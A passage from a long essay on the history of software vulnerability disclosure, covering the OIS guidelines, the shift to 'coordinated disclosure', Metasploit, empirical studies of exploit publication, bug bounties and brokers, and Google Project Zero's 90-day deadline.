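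OIS released its guidelines in July 2003. IT World Canada gives the main terms with the draft's numbers: seven days for the vendor to respond, 30 days to find a fix, and 30 more before the finder could release exploit code. A preliminary version also recommended binding arbitration when a finder and a vendor could not agree, according to Datamation's *Draft Vuln Warning Guidelines Released*.

Finders at that summer's Black Hat conference asked what would happen to a vendor who ignored the OIS guidelines. *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process* (Fisher, 2003) reported that there would be no penalty. OIS had left penalties out on purpose because the plan was voluntary and nobody could police vendors, and its members said the public would judge vendors instead. Wysopal admitted that vendors might "not do the right thing". Culp insisted that the guidelines increased the pressure on Microsoft,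 since a finder would know when the company was stalling.

Few independent finders believed him. Thor Larholm, a researcher at PivX Solutions, called the guidelines "a specification made by vendors for vendors". OIS did not admit independent researchers, who did most of the work it wanted to regulate. When OIS asked for comments on Bugtraq in 2004, Pete Herzog of the security institute ISECOM called the process elitist. He objected that the guidelines let selected groups learn about a flaw before the public and did not explain what would happen if one of those groups sold the information.

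Some also feared that a voluntary rule would turn into law. Dave Aitel, who had left @stake to start his own firm, said in *OIS Fights Internet Danger* (Fisher, 2004) that the group wanted to go to Congress and claim to have the community's support. Wysopal answered that the document explicitly opposed legislation, but that didn't address Herzog's worry that existing laws might already be enough to frighten researchers once an industry standard defined proper conduct.

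OIS had defenders, including Larry Seltzer, a columnist for eWeek. He thought the guidelines merely described decent behaviour and that releasing exploit code was wrong even if a vendor ignored the report. But he couldn't see how the members would get anyone else to follow the guidelines, and called the effort "more a matter of social pressure". He also noticed that OIS would have trouble getting even its own members to follow them, since Symantec, a founding member, now owned Bugtraq, where finders routinely posted the details they prohibited.

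A second version of the guidelines came out in September 2004. At the end of 2005, Cencini and colleagues still knew of no scheme that the field had adopted uniformly, and when Microsoft announced a new disclosure policy in 2010, it did not mention OIS. The terms weren't outlandish, and Maiffret and others already did much of what the guidelines required. Finders objected more to having rules written for them by a group of vendors and their business partners that would not admit them.

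### What held the rules up

Scott Blake of BindView, another founding member of OIS, grew impatient with the complaints about missing penalties. "The stick of full disclosure has worked," he told Fisher, and he thought researchers should now be more lenient with vendors. He was conceding that vendors had improved because finders could publish. Finders had that power without any of the documents, and a finder who agreed to wait 30 days could still publish afterward.

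Public credit was the main thing a vendor could offer a finder in return. Christey and Wysopal wrote that if a finder has followed the process, "the Vendor MUST provide credit to that reporter". For a finder who published early, they used MAY instead. They explained that some people thought academic honesty required credit for any discovery, while others did not want to reward finders who skipped the process.

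A vendor can easily credit the finder of a flaw in its advisory, and that credit can help the finder get a job. Cencini and colleagues observed that employers and customers judged security researchers largely by the flaws they had found, so being first mattered a great deal. Rain forest puppy asked for credit above all and discouraged payment, because a vendor could mistake a request for money for extortion. If a vendor left out the finder's name, the finder might not follow the policy next time. This threat works only when both sides expect to deal with each other again, as Microsoft and eEye did, and not when someone finds a single flaw by accident.

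Credit can also be a reason to publish everything on the first day, because a finder who waits for a patch may see a rival announce the same flaw first. The draft partly addressed this with a provision that a finder in that position MAY announce that they were already working with the vendor.

Christey and Wysopal wanted concern for reputation to influence everyone involved. They wrote that the security community SHOULD "publicly recognize all Vendors, Reporters, and Coordinators who follow" the process. Vendors and regular finders SHOULD each publish a policy stating where they comply and where they don't. Finders SHOULD also record the date on which they notified a vendor, so that others could track how long the repair took. Without such records, a slow vendor's reputation depends on who complains most loudly. Klaus had asked CERT/CC for a graph of much the same information in 1994.

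They also wrote that "The Customer SHOULD give preference to products whose Vendors follow responsible disclosure practices." This was probably the weakest support, because they remarked elsewhere that many customers do not care about the nature of a vulnerability, and such customers are unlikely to change supplier over how a vendor handled one. Culp had also tried to recruit customers, but for the opposite purpose, suggesting that companies ask security consultants about their policy on information anarchy before hiring them.

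Simplicity helped as well. Seth Arnold of the security company WireX wrote in a 2003 discussion of disclosure that people would take part only if the rules were easy and gave credit where it was due. He thought RFPolicy did well on both counts, though large companies were unlikely to promote it because no formal organisation had endorsed it. He suspected that having to read more than a page put people off doing the right thing, and the IETF draft ran to 27 pages.

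### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

In July 2010 Microsoft stopped using the word "responsible" for disclosure, which Guninski and Maiffret had objected to. Matt Thomlinson, a general manager there, announced the change, and Katie Moussouris gave the background the same day in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). She wrote that vendors had generally used "responsible disclosure" to mean telling only the vendor until there was a patch. She thought the argument over the name was getting in the way. Wysopal, who had put "responsible" in the title of his draft, now thought the word "too loaded".

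Her colleague Mike Reavey said in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the new policy was the old one, "just renamed". The one real addition was that the finder and the vendor could publish together before the patch if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Microsoft chose this trigger because many independent observers can see whether attacks are happening, whereas good faith is a matter of opinion. The company also promised to follow the policy when its own staff found flaws in other companies' products. But it set no deadline and asked finders to be flexible when repairs took longer than expected.

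The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting a standard at the same time, and it too had dropped "Responsible" from the title in April 2010, as Moussouris mentioned in Microsoft's *Listening on All Ports*. The standard, ISO/IEC 29147, came out in 2014. Duo describes it as guidance for vendors on how to receive vulnerability reports and tell people about the fix. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the steps in between, when the vendor investigates the report and develops the fix.

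A formal standards body had agreed to write about human practices, twelve years after the IETF declined to. But these standards are addressed to vendors and say little about what finders should do. That was sensible, because a company can adopt an ISO standard and show its customers that it has done so, while a lone finder like Mara has no customers and little reason to buy a copy.

CERT/CC's 2017 guide addresses finders but changed little on timing. It describes 45 days as a general target, which a vendor can ask to extend, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the October 2000 rule in almost the same words.

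### Did the written rules change what people did?

The basic sequence in the written rules, telling the vendor, waiting and then publishing, was mostly what people were already doing. 8LGM had warned SCO before publishing in 1994. Culp, who had strong reason to portray finders as reckless, wrote that most of the security community already followed common-sense rules of this kind. Christey described the draft as an attempt to record the best current practices.

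The texts also came from a small circle of people, who used them to record the points they no longer disputed after a decade of arguing with each other. Weld Pond, Levy and Cooper helped with the first version of RFPolicy. Christey and Wysopal thanked rain forest puppy, Levy, Cooper, Culp and CERT/CC's Hernan for comments on theirs. Eight years later, Microsoft thanked Christey and Wysopal, among others, as reviewers.

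The deadlines were newer, since neither five working days nor 45 days was customary before someone wrote those figures down. CERT/CC began to publish flaws that it would previously have kept private. It is much harder to tell whether other finders and vendors changed their behaviour, because that requires the dates of private reports from before and after each text appeared, and hardly anyone published them.

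Rain forest puppy and CERT/CC made rules for their own conduct and needed nobody's agreement to follow them. The IETF draft and the OIS guidelines set terms for everybody, so they could work only with the consent of people who distrusted their authors, and those people didn't give it. Google's Project Zero later set a 90-day deadline, which was also a rule about when its own researchers would publish.

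## 2001 to 2021: publishing and selling exploit code

The rules that people in the field wrote between 2000 and 2002 did not settle what to do with exploit code, and people still disagree about it. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, by a defender at the Austrian university JKU, argues that the debate about publishing a flaw's details is over, since most people favour publishing them once the vendor has had reasonable time. According to the paper, the debate is more heated when the finder includes working code.

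### What working code adds

An administrator can install the Tallybox patch without Mara's exploit, but can use the exploit to check that the attack fails on the patched server, and may also find an unpatched copy in a branch office. People who write detection rules can run the exploit on a spare machine to see what traces it leaves in the logs. The exploit can also persuade a vendor or manager who doubts that the flaw is serious.

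Defenders are often slow to use this help. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), which describes a way to turn public exploits into detection rules automatically, examined 45 vulnerabilities. Three widely used collections of rules covered 37 of them. For 33 of those, an exploit had been public, and so available to attackers, for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared.

Published exploit code helps less skilled attackers most, since skilled ones can often work out the flaw from the patch. Bonderud (2016) describes a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers had used against selected targets in South Korea before Microsoft fixed it. After the patch, researchers at the security firm Theori wrote a proof of concept, which ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub. Criminals then copied it into Neutrino, a ready-made, mass-market kit for infecting computers, and changed only a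 few lines at the beginning.

Opponents of publishing attack tools also argue that free tools spare attackers development costs that defenders could have forced them to pay (summarised in Litvak 2020, *VB2020*). Supporters reply that new researchers learn from the tools and that defenders need them to test their own protection (Virus Bulletin 2020, *VB2020 presentation & paper*).

### Metasploit becomes an ordinary tool

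In 2003 HD Moore worked on a penetration-testing team, which clients paid to break into their networks and report how it got in. The team relied on exploits from the internet, most of which were useless for professional work. Many were written for a single version of a program and lacked what a tester needed to adapt them. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that his managers gave him no time to fix this, so he did it for fun, at first as a game in which the exploits were weapons.

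HD Moore released Metasploit in October 2003 with 11 exploits behind a common menu. Most people who didn't ignore it told him it was a terrible idea or that he had built it badly. The second version, six months later, had 19 exploits, all rewritten from scratch. Experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a "script kiddie tool", one for attackers who run other people's code without understanding it. Others accused Moore of arming those attackers. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in an article titled *HD Moore*, that he had been fired "a bunch of times" and often had to explain himself to company boards.

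Rapid7, a company that sold software for finding vulnerabilities, bought Metasploit in October 2009. It agreed to fund five full-time developers and keep the core free, according to Risky Business' *H D Moore sells Metasploit*. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore said Metasploit had about 33,000 users when Rapid7 bought it and 200,000 to 300,000 a month a year or two later. The two figures may not count the same thing, but the growth was clearly large. He also said that in the early years many people had doubted the tool was safe or even legal to use. Having a company maintain the code and take users' calls removed some of that doubt. Testers also had a reason to prefer Metasploit, because an exploit that several people have checked is less likely to damage a client's server than one from a stranger's website.

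Moore argued that "the bad guys don't need Metasploit", so publishing it only gave administrators the tools attackers already had. That is plausible for skilled attackers but not for the unskilled ones who had worried Pethia, and Litvak found enough attackers using free published tools to draw a map of them. Metasploit became respectable because defenders found it useful, which didn't require its critics to agree that it was harmless.

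### What happened to 473 exploited vulnerabilities

Both sides had argued mostly from individual cases until Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) tried to measure the effects of early publication. Kenna, which sold software that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to patch first, commissioned the study and supplied the data. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the analysis.

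More than 18,000 vulnerabilities entered the CVE list in 2019, and six sources, including the network sensors of the security company Fortinet, showed attacks on 473 of them. Cyentia followed those 473 until the middle of 2020 and compared the dates of the patch, the first public exploit code and the attacks with how quickly organisations fixed their machines. The extent of exploitation varied widely, and for three-quarters of these vulnerabilities, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks.

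When exploit code was public before the patch, attacks occurred an average of 47 days earlier relative to the patch date. Cyentia compared how quickly attacks spread with how quickly organisations patched. Over about 15 months, attackers were ahead for 9 months in the whole sample, and for 12 when code came before the patch. The study reports inconsistent figures for how often code came before the patch, with 24% in a chart and "about a third" in the text.

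Kenna Security announced in its press release *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) that attackers gained a 47-day advantage. The study was more careful and offered three possible effects of releasing exploit code early: organisations patch sooner, they detect attacks sooner, or attackers start sooner. The data already counted against the first. In *I once called vuln researchers NVPs. Are they MVPs instead?*, a Cyentia Institute author who had long opposed early release took the second seriously. Security companies often build detection signatures from exploit code, so sensors might only have begun detecting attacks that were already happening.

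The follow-up, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), used almost 60,000 vulnerabilities and repair records from nearly 500 organisations. The average shift was now 98 days, although it grew with the length of the observation period. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when exploit code preceded the patch and 53 days otherwise. Detection signatures also came later in the first case. Cyentia rejected the two explanations that favoured early publication and concluded that publishing early helps attackers more than defenders.

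That conclusion may be right, but the 47 and 98 days are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because Cyentia counted from the patch. Suppose attackers begin using a flaw 60 days after it becomes public, whether or not anyone publishes exploit code. The first attack then comes 60 days after the patch if the vendor patches the flaw the day it becomes public, but only 13 days after the patch if the vendor takes 47 days. Finders are more likely to publish code before the patch when the vendor is slow, so slow vendors may account for some of the shift.

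The signature test has a similar weakness. Cyentia suspected that signatures came sooner in the patch-first cases because vendors and security companies had coordinated. The test therefore compares early exploit code with a coordinated release, and does not show whether exploit code helps defenders once a flaw is public and unpatched.

Neither volume tested Klaus's claim about SCO, that publicity makes vendors write patches faster. The 63 and 53 days measure how long customers took to fix their machines. The first volume says that exploit code published before a patch contradicts the idea that exploits prompt patches, but Klaus would have expected the patch to follow the code.

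The second volume gives a better idea of how often attacks accompany code. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% had public code and were exploited. So attackers exploited about 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code and about 2.6% of those without. Among the exploited vulnerabilities, those with code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations. The code probably explains part of these differences, as the Neutrino case suggests, but people also tend to write exploits for flaws that are easy and worthwhile to exploit, which attackers would prefer anyway.

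The findings of a later study by the security company Mandiant partly conflict with this. The study examined 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 and found no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once code was available. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's software, despite immediate publicity and several published exploits, because using it reliably took a lot of skill. Attackers had exploited 97 of the 138 vulnerabilities before there was a patch, which leaves only 41 for studying how published exploit code affects attacks after a patch.

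The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mandiant examined when attacks began, while Kenna's fifteenfold difference is in the total volume of attacks. Public code could have little effect on when the first attack happens but still greatly increase the number of attackers who follow. Both studies found that most vulnerabilities with public code had no known attacks, 72% in Mandiant's data and about 80% in Kenna's. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, likewise calls public code and actual attacks "only loosely linked", since many attacks use code that nobody publishes.

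Exploit code also appears less often before a patch than after it. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* matched 11,079 exploits in a public database to catalogued vulnerabilities and found that 14% had appeared before the patch. Half appeared in the month after the patch. Organisations in Kenna's first study needed about a month to fix half of their vulnerable machines, which means that much of this code is published while many users are still exposed. Kenna advised finders to wait longer after the patch before releasing an exploit, much as Christey and Wysopal had proposed in 2002.

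### Bounties and brokers

A finder could also sell a flaw. iDefense, an American security firm, began buying unpublished flaws in 2002, and TippingPoint, which sold network defences, followed in 2005 with its Zero Day Initiative. Both firms reported the flaws they bought to the affected vendors and gave their own customers early warning or protection. Levy had objected in 2001 to giving paying clients that kind of head start, but these firms gave the finder a share of the money.

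Vendors also paid for vulnerabilities, through bug bounties. Netscape tried these in the 1990s and Mozilla in the 2000s, and Google and Meta made them famous in the early 2010s (Plantin and Hurel, 2025, *The platformization of cybersecurity*). The US Department of Defense gave them official respectability in 2016 with its Hack the Pentagon event. By then, companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd were running programs for other organisations, finding hackers and handling payments.

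Bounties supported coordinated disclosure by rewarding finders for reporting privately. Public credit had done this before, but only for finders who wanted a reputation. A nervous finder could also take a bounty as a sign that the vendor welcomed reports.

Plantin and Hurel cite earlier research showing that the large platforms had taken control of when finders could publish and what they earned. A finder who would lose a fee by publishing has largely given up the threat of publication, which had made vendors cooperate. If the vendor pays and then delays the repair, users are no safer. Finders can still bargain to some extent, since the program managers Plantin and Hurel interviewed usually had to negotiate the publication date with the hacker.

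Brokers undercut the norm more directly by buying exploits and selling them to governments, which wanted them for spying or policing. An exploit loses most of its value to a government once the vendor patches the flaw, so brokers also paid finders to keep the flaw secret. Users had no way of knowing that they remained exposed to the government that bought the exploit and to anyone else who found the same flaw.

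Brokers and governments could also pay far more than vendors. In 2007 Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, described selling an exploit for a Linux program to a government agency for $50,000. Mozilla was then paying $500 for a serious flaw. Two years later Miller and two other well-known finders, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov, announced that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". In 2012 the French firm VUPEN broke into Google's Chrome browser at a hacking contest and turned down the $60,000 Google offered for the full details, because it wanted to keep them for its government customers. By 2019 a successor firm, Zerodium, was advertising up to $2.5 million for one kind of attack on Android phones. Advertised prices don't prove what anyone paid, but they gave finders an idea of how much money they might be giving up by reporting a flaw to a vendor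 in return for thanks. Governments later tried to restrict this trade, partly through export controls.

Most finders did not really have this choice, because brokers wanted reliable attacks on phones and browsers, which few people can produce. Most bounty hunters look for more ordinary flaws. A few report often and earn high rewards, while most report rarely and earn little or nothing. Katie Moussouris, formerly of Microsoft, said that even skilled hunters "rarely make a good living by Western standards". Critics compare bounty hunters to gig workers, because they search at their own expense and the client decides which results to pay for. *The regimes of ethical hacking* describes the outcome as a market that had partly turned vulnerabilities into a commodity.

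Judging by Mosk's figures, the work seems to be occasional. He followed 7,237 outside finders who had each received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. In an average month from January 2025 until the spring of 2026, fewer than one in twenty received credit for another. Credits leave out rejected reports and work in progress, so finders may have worked more often than this without necessarily being paid more.

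Clients had problems too. The managers in Plantin and Hurel's interviews complained of "noise", the many reports that were duplicates, irrelevant or copied from an automatic scanner. Large companies attracted the best hunters, while small ones struggled to find any. Volunteer maintainers were worse off still, because a bounty normally pays the person who finds a flaw but not the person who fixes it.

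### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In early March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for Exchange, its mail server, which hackers linked to the Chinese state were already attacking. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* cites reports that intruders broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. About a week after the patches, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, soon took it down.

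GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed exploit code for a vulnerability in Microsoft Exchange. It explained that its rules did not allow exploit code for a recently disclosed vulnerability under active attack. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, was appalled that Microsoft's site had removed code aimed at a Microsoft product that already had a patch. Another critic, quoted in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, asked whether Metasploit had no benefit either. By 2021, people could cite Metasploit, the "script kiddie tool", as the obvious example of acceptable attack code.

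Other researchers complained of a double standard, because GitHub had left up exploits for other companies' patched software. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) expressed some sympathy for Microsoft, since tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argued that the removal kept defenders from studying the exploit while attackers continued their attacks. The removal can't have protected servers or hindered defenders much, because copies stayed on other sites, including GitHub's competitor GitLab, as Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reported.

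GitHub asked the security community for comments on its rules in April, according to G5 Cyber Security's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks*. The June policy expressly allowed dual-use research, including exploits. It let GitHub restrict such code in rare cases, when attackers were using the site to deliver an attack, and gave the code's authors a way to appeal. This ground for restricting code was narrower than the reason GitHub had given for removing Jang's exploit.

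GitHub, a private company, had imposed a penalty within hours, which had never happened under any disclosure policy. But the penalty applied only on GitHub's own website, and GitHub's owner had an interest in the case. Researchers could also put pressure on GitHub, because it depends on programmers choosing to use it and some critics were threatening to take their work elsewhere. In response to their complaints, GitHub adopted a written rule and an appeal procedure without any regulator taking part.

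### Linux and the University of Minnesota

The other 2021 case concerned how researchers treat software maintainers. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a contributor could get vulnerabilities into Linux by disguising them as small fixes. In August 2020, without asking anyone's permission, they sent flawed patches under false names to the developers who review changes. They said they had stepped in before any of the flaws could enter the code.

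In April 2021 a student in the same group sent more patches, which reviewers found useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, took them for another experiment, although the student said they came from a new automatic tool. Kroah-Hartman announced that Linux would reject contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. Within a week the department had suspended the research, and Wu and Lu had apologised and withdrawn their paper.

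This sanction required no court or government agency, and it was much stronger than GitHub's. Jang could post the code on another website, but there is only one official version of Linux, and researchers who study it need its developers' cooperation. The university also had a reputation to protect.

The ban was also blunt, covering students and professors who had nothing to do with the experiment. Developers then had to recheck more than 400 earlier contributions from the university, and found the great majority sound. The ban could not have stopped the original experiment, because Wu and Lu had used false names and ordinary email accounts, as a real saboteur would.

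Two earlier checks had failed to stop the work. The university's ethics board had decided that it was not research on human subjects, although the experiment deceived reviewers to see how they would respond. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading academic conferences, then accepted the paper. Its organisers acknowledged in May 2021 that they should have examined the ethics more closely during review, and they set up a research ethics committee for the following year's conference.

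In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM published a paper whose method made people's web browsers test, without their knowledge, whether censored sites were reachable. The conference's program committee printed a statement of its ethical concerns above the text. Later, ethics committees went further by letting specialists question authors before acceptance. Review before acceptance matters to academics because their careers depend on publication, much as an independent finder's may depend on public credit.

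A conference can also examine harms that a disclosure policy leaves out. Christey and Wysopal's draft, for instance, did not address experiments on a vendor's staff. The weakness of conference review is that the committee sees a paper only after the researchers have done the work. Rejection may deter the next group, but it cannot restore the time the Linux developers lost, and it does not affect finders who never submit papers.

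## 2003 to 2022: deadlines, and the evidence on whether they work

Rain forest puppy and CERT/CC based their deadlines on experience. Neither had tested whether a deadline makes vendors act faster or worked out how long it should be. Economists at Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT/CC is based, studied both questions over the next few years.

### Why a vendor takes too long

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu set out the theory in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor learns of a flaw and decides how many days, τ, to spend on the patch. The cost of developing the patch, C(τ), falls as τ grows, because programmers have to drop other work to finish one quickly. Customers' losses to attackers, L(τ), grow with each day of delay. The vendor bears only a share of these losses, λ, through lost sales and complaints.

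The vendor picks the τ that minimises C(τ) + λL(τ), but the cost to the vendor and its customers together is C(τ) + L(τ). If λ is less than 1, even an honest and competent vendor keeps waiting after the point where another day costs customers more than it saves in programmers' time.

Once the deadline passes and the details are public, more attackers can use the flaw, so customers' losses and the vendor's share of them grow faster. The vendor can avoid this by releasing a patch before the deadline.

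Some invented figures for Tallybox illustrate the effect. Suppose a patch delivered on day τ costs the company $625,000 divided by τ, which is $25,000 on day 25 and $12,500 on day 50. Until the patch arrives, customers lose $1,000 a day while few attackers know about the flaw and $20,000 a day once it is published. The company bears a quarter of the customers' losses and chooses the patch date that costs it least in total.

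| Deadline | Day of the patch | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $12,500 | $50,000 | $62,500 |
| 25 days | 25 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 5 days | 11 | $56,000 | $129,000 | $185,000 |
| Immediate publication | 11 | $56,000 | $224,000 | $280,000 |

Immediate publication gets a patch quickly but does the most harm, because customers spend eleven days exposed to a publicly known flaw. The company misses the five-day deadline because working that fast would cost it more than being late. With any deadline between 12 and 50 days, the company releases the patch on the last day allowed, and a 25-day deadline gives the lowest total.

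Arora, Telang and Xu likewise concluded that someone acting in the public interest should give the vendor less time, so that the patch comes out sooner. They also found that allowing more time does not always produce a better patch. A shorter deadline makes more sense when some users can protect themselves without a patch, as Tallybox's customers could by taking their login pages offline.

Finding the best deadline requires knowing these costs, though, and neither CERT/CC nor Mara does. The costs also differ greatly between products such as web browsers and processors. A fixed deadline such as 45 days is a guess at what is tolerable for most products, with the advantage that everyone knows it beforehand.

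### What vendors did after publication

In 1994, Spafford had asked for data on whether publicity made vendors patch faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws that were already public and flaws that were still private.

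Disclosure made vendors that had not yet released a patch 137% more likely to do so at any given moment, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 137% figure does not mean that more than twice as many flaws were eventually patched. The 2010 journal version gives the same result as an increase of nearly two and a half times, since 137% more likely means 2.37 times as likely.

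If the daily chance of a patch stayed constant, a saving of 29 days would cut the average wait from about 50 days to about 21. The earlier Tallybox example assumed that an alarmed vendor could patch the flaw in ten days. If the patch takes 21 days, full disclosure gives the forty groups a total of 840 attacker-days instead of 400. It then does less harm than coordinated disclosure only if at least 17 of the forty already know about the flaw, rather than 8. So publicity can speed up a patch considerably and still leave customers worse off than if the finder had waited.

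Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, that open-source vendors patched faster than others, and that flaws CERT/CC had not handled took longer to patch. They suggested that CERT/CC sped up patching because it communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis. If so, a coordinator can shorten the wait for a patch by helping vendors as well as by putting pressure on them.

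The study measured the effect of publishing flaws, but a deadline is supposed to work by threatening publication. When a vendor meets a deadline, the flaw isn't published early, so a deadline's successes would appear in the data as quick patches for private flaws. CERT/CC's 45-day rule had been in force since October 2000 and probably covered many of the private reports, which would make the gap between public and private flaws smaller than it would have been without deadlines.

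In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), Derek Jones returned to the team's released data for 2001 to 2003. He says it came from the US National Vulnerability Database, so it may be the second data set the team used in 2010 to check its results. His graph shows that vendors took longer to respond to public flaws than to private ones. He suggested that people tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and that vendors deal with these first.

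To allow for this, Jones fitted a Cox model, a standard method for estimating what makes an event happen sooner or later. He concluded that patches for private flaws took 35% longer on average, with a difference of about 90% for the least severe flaws and 13% for the most severe. He called this model's fit very poor, and a revised model put the average at 63%.

He seems to have read the sign of the coefficient backwards. When the event is a patch, a positive coefficient means a higher daily chance of a patch, and so a shorter wait. His overall coefficient for private disclosure is about 0.3, which means a patch is 35% more likely on any given day if the flaw was disclosed privately. This result agrees with his graph but contradicts his conclusion and the original study.

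The average also combines years with opposite results. For a flaw of average severity, his coefficients imply that a private flaw was about 2.8 times as likely as a public one to be patched on a given day in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002 and only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. A change in which flaws people chose to publish seems the more likely cause, because it is hard to think of a change in vendors' behaviour that would explain the reversal.

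Finders' reasons for publishing can bias any study of this kind. Publication looks useless when a finder publishes after giving up on a slow vendor, and effective when a finder publishes just before the patch is ready. A model can adjust for severity, which is in the records, but the finder's reasons are not recorded. The careful study favours Klaus's side of the argument with Spafford, but its result depends on how well it dealt with this bias.

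### Google sets 90 days

In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who look for flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it, whether or not there was a patch.

Microsoft objected publicly within six months. It had a patch ready for 13 January 2015, one of its monthly release days, and asked Project Zero to wait until then. Project Zero published the vulnerability on 11 January because the 90 days had run out. Chris Betz of Microsoft's Security Response Center complained that this felt like a "gotcha" that harmed customers.

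If all forty of Tallybox's attackers could use a flaw for two extra days, the harm would be 80 attacker-days. Those two days did not benefit Microsoft's customers. But if a team extends its deadline whenever a vendor says it is nearly ready, many vendors will say so, and Project Zero had hundreds of later reports to consider.

Google's Project Zero relaxed its 90-day deadline in February 2015. A vendor could now have up to 14 more days if it told the team before the deadline that it had scheduled a patch within that time. This extension would have covered Microsoft's January patch. Deadlines would also no longer fall on weekends or US public holidays. Google said it had listened to outside feedback, and it extended the 90-day rule to researchers in the rest of the company. It called 90 days "middle-of-the-road", since CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90 and the Zero Day Initiative 120.

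Google's main argument for a deadline was that attackers invest much more than defenders in looking for flaws, so when a defender finds a serious flaw, advanced attackers often already know about it. In the Tallybox arithmetic, this means *k* is usually above zero. Tim Willis of Project Zero wrote in 2020 that the team regularly found flaws that real attackers had already exploited. When the team knew that attackers were using a flaw, it set a deadline of only seven days.

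Some vendors had a different complaint, that Project Zero published details before most users had installed the patch. Until 2020 the team could publish as soon as there was a patch, so the details might appear 70 days earlier for a vendor who finished in 20 days than for one who took the full 90. Willis did not accept that early details were harmful, because attackers could get the information anyway. Nevertheless, the team began a one-year trial of normally publishing on day 90 even if the patch came earlier, which would give a fast vendor's customers more time to update.

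Project Zero also hoped this would produce better patches. Vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", in Willis's phrase, and attackers could revive an exploit with small changes. He conceded that pressure for speed might have made such patches more common. In 2021 the team settled on publishing 30 days after any patch that met the deadline, close to the grace period Christey and Wysopal had proposed in 2002.

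### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about a weakness in the design of their processors. To save time, a processor runs some instructions before it is clear that the program will need them. Horn found that a malicious program could use the traces these instructions leave to read memory it should not be able to access, including passwords. The attacks became known as Spectre and Meltdown and affected most of the world's computers.

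No single vendor could fix the problem alone, so chip makers had to coordinate with cloud providers and the makers of operating systems and browsers. Some of the defences also slowed machines down. Project Zero did not publish at its 90-day deadline, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making large, poorly explained changes in a hurry. The news came out on 3 January, 216 days after Horn's report.

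This was one of only two exceptions Project Zero made to its deadline in five years, by Willis's count. It is easy to defend under the economists' model, in which the best deadline is a long one when a patch is very expensive to hurry and publication exposes nearly everyone. Still, the team had refused Microsoft two extra days in 2015. This time it allowed an extra 126 for a repair that Google also needed for its own products, though Microsoft was among the companies that benefited.

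The long embargo also favoured large companies, which had months to prepare, while many smaller ones learned of the problem from the news. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed US cybersecurity officials before the problem became public. During the embargo, two other teams, at Graz University of Technology and the German firm Cyberus, independently found Meltdown and reported it to Intel. An attacker could have found it in those months too.

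### What the Project Zero record shows

Project Zero's public tracker let anyone compare how long vendors took to fix the flaws the team had reported. Google's first count, in February 2015, covered 154 flaws that vendors had fixed, 85% of them within 90 days. Adobe had fixed all 37 flaws in its Flash player on time.

Of the 73 flaws that the team had both reported and seen fixed since 1 October 2014, 95% were fixed within 90 days. This figure may overstate the improvement, because it left out flaws that were still unfixed. By mid-February, a flaw reported after mid-November could be counted only if the vendor had fixed it in less than 90 days.

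Willis wrote that around the time the team started, some repairs had taken more than six months, and that by 2019 vendors were fixing 97.7% of flaws under the deadline. Ryan Schoen, also of Project Zero, published fuller figures in 2022. From 2019 to 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under the standard deadline. Vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%), declined to fix 14, and not yet fixed 11.

Schoen's breakdown by deadline covers 346 of the fixed flaws. Vendors fixed 294 of these (85%) by day 90, the same share as in February 2015. They fixed another 10% during the 14-day grace period and 5% later. The two figures for day 90 do not prove that vendors had failed to improve, because the targets had changed and the later data had no equivalent of the 37 quick repairs to Flash. But much of the apparent improvement in meeting the deadline comes from counting fixes made during the grace period, which did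 not exist at first.

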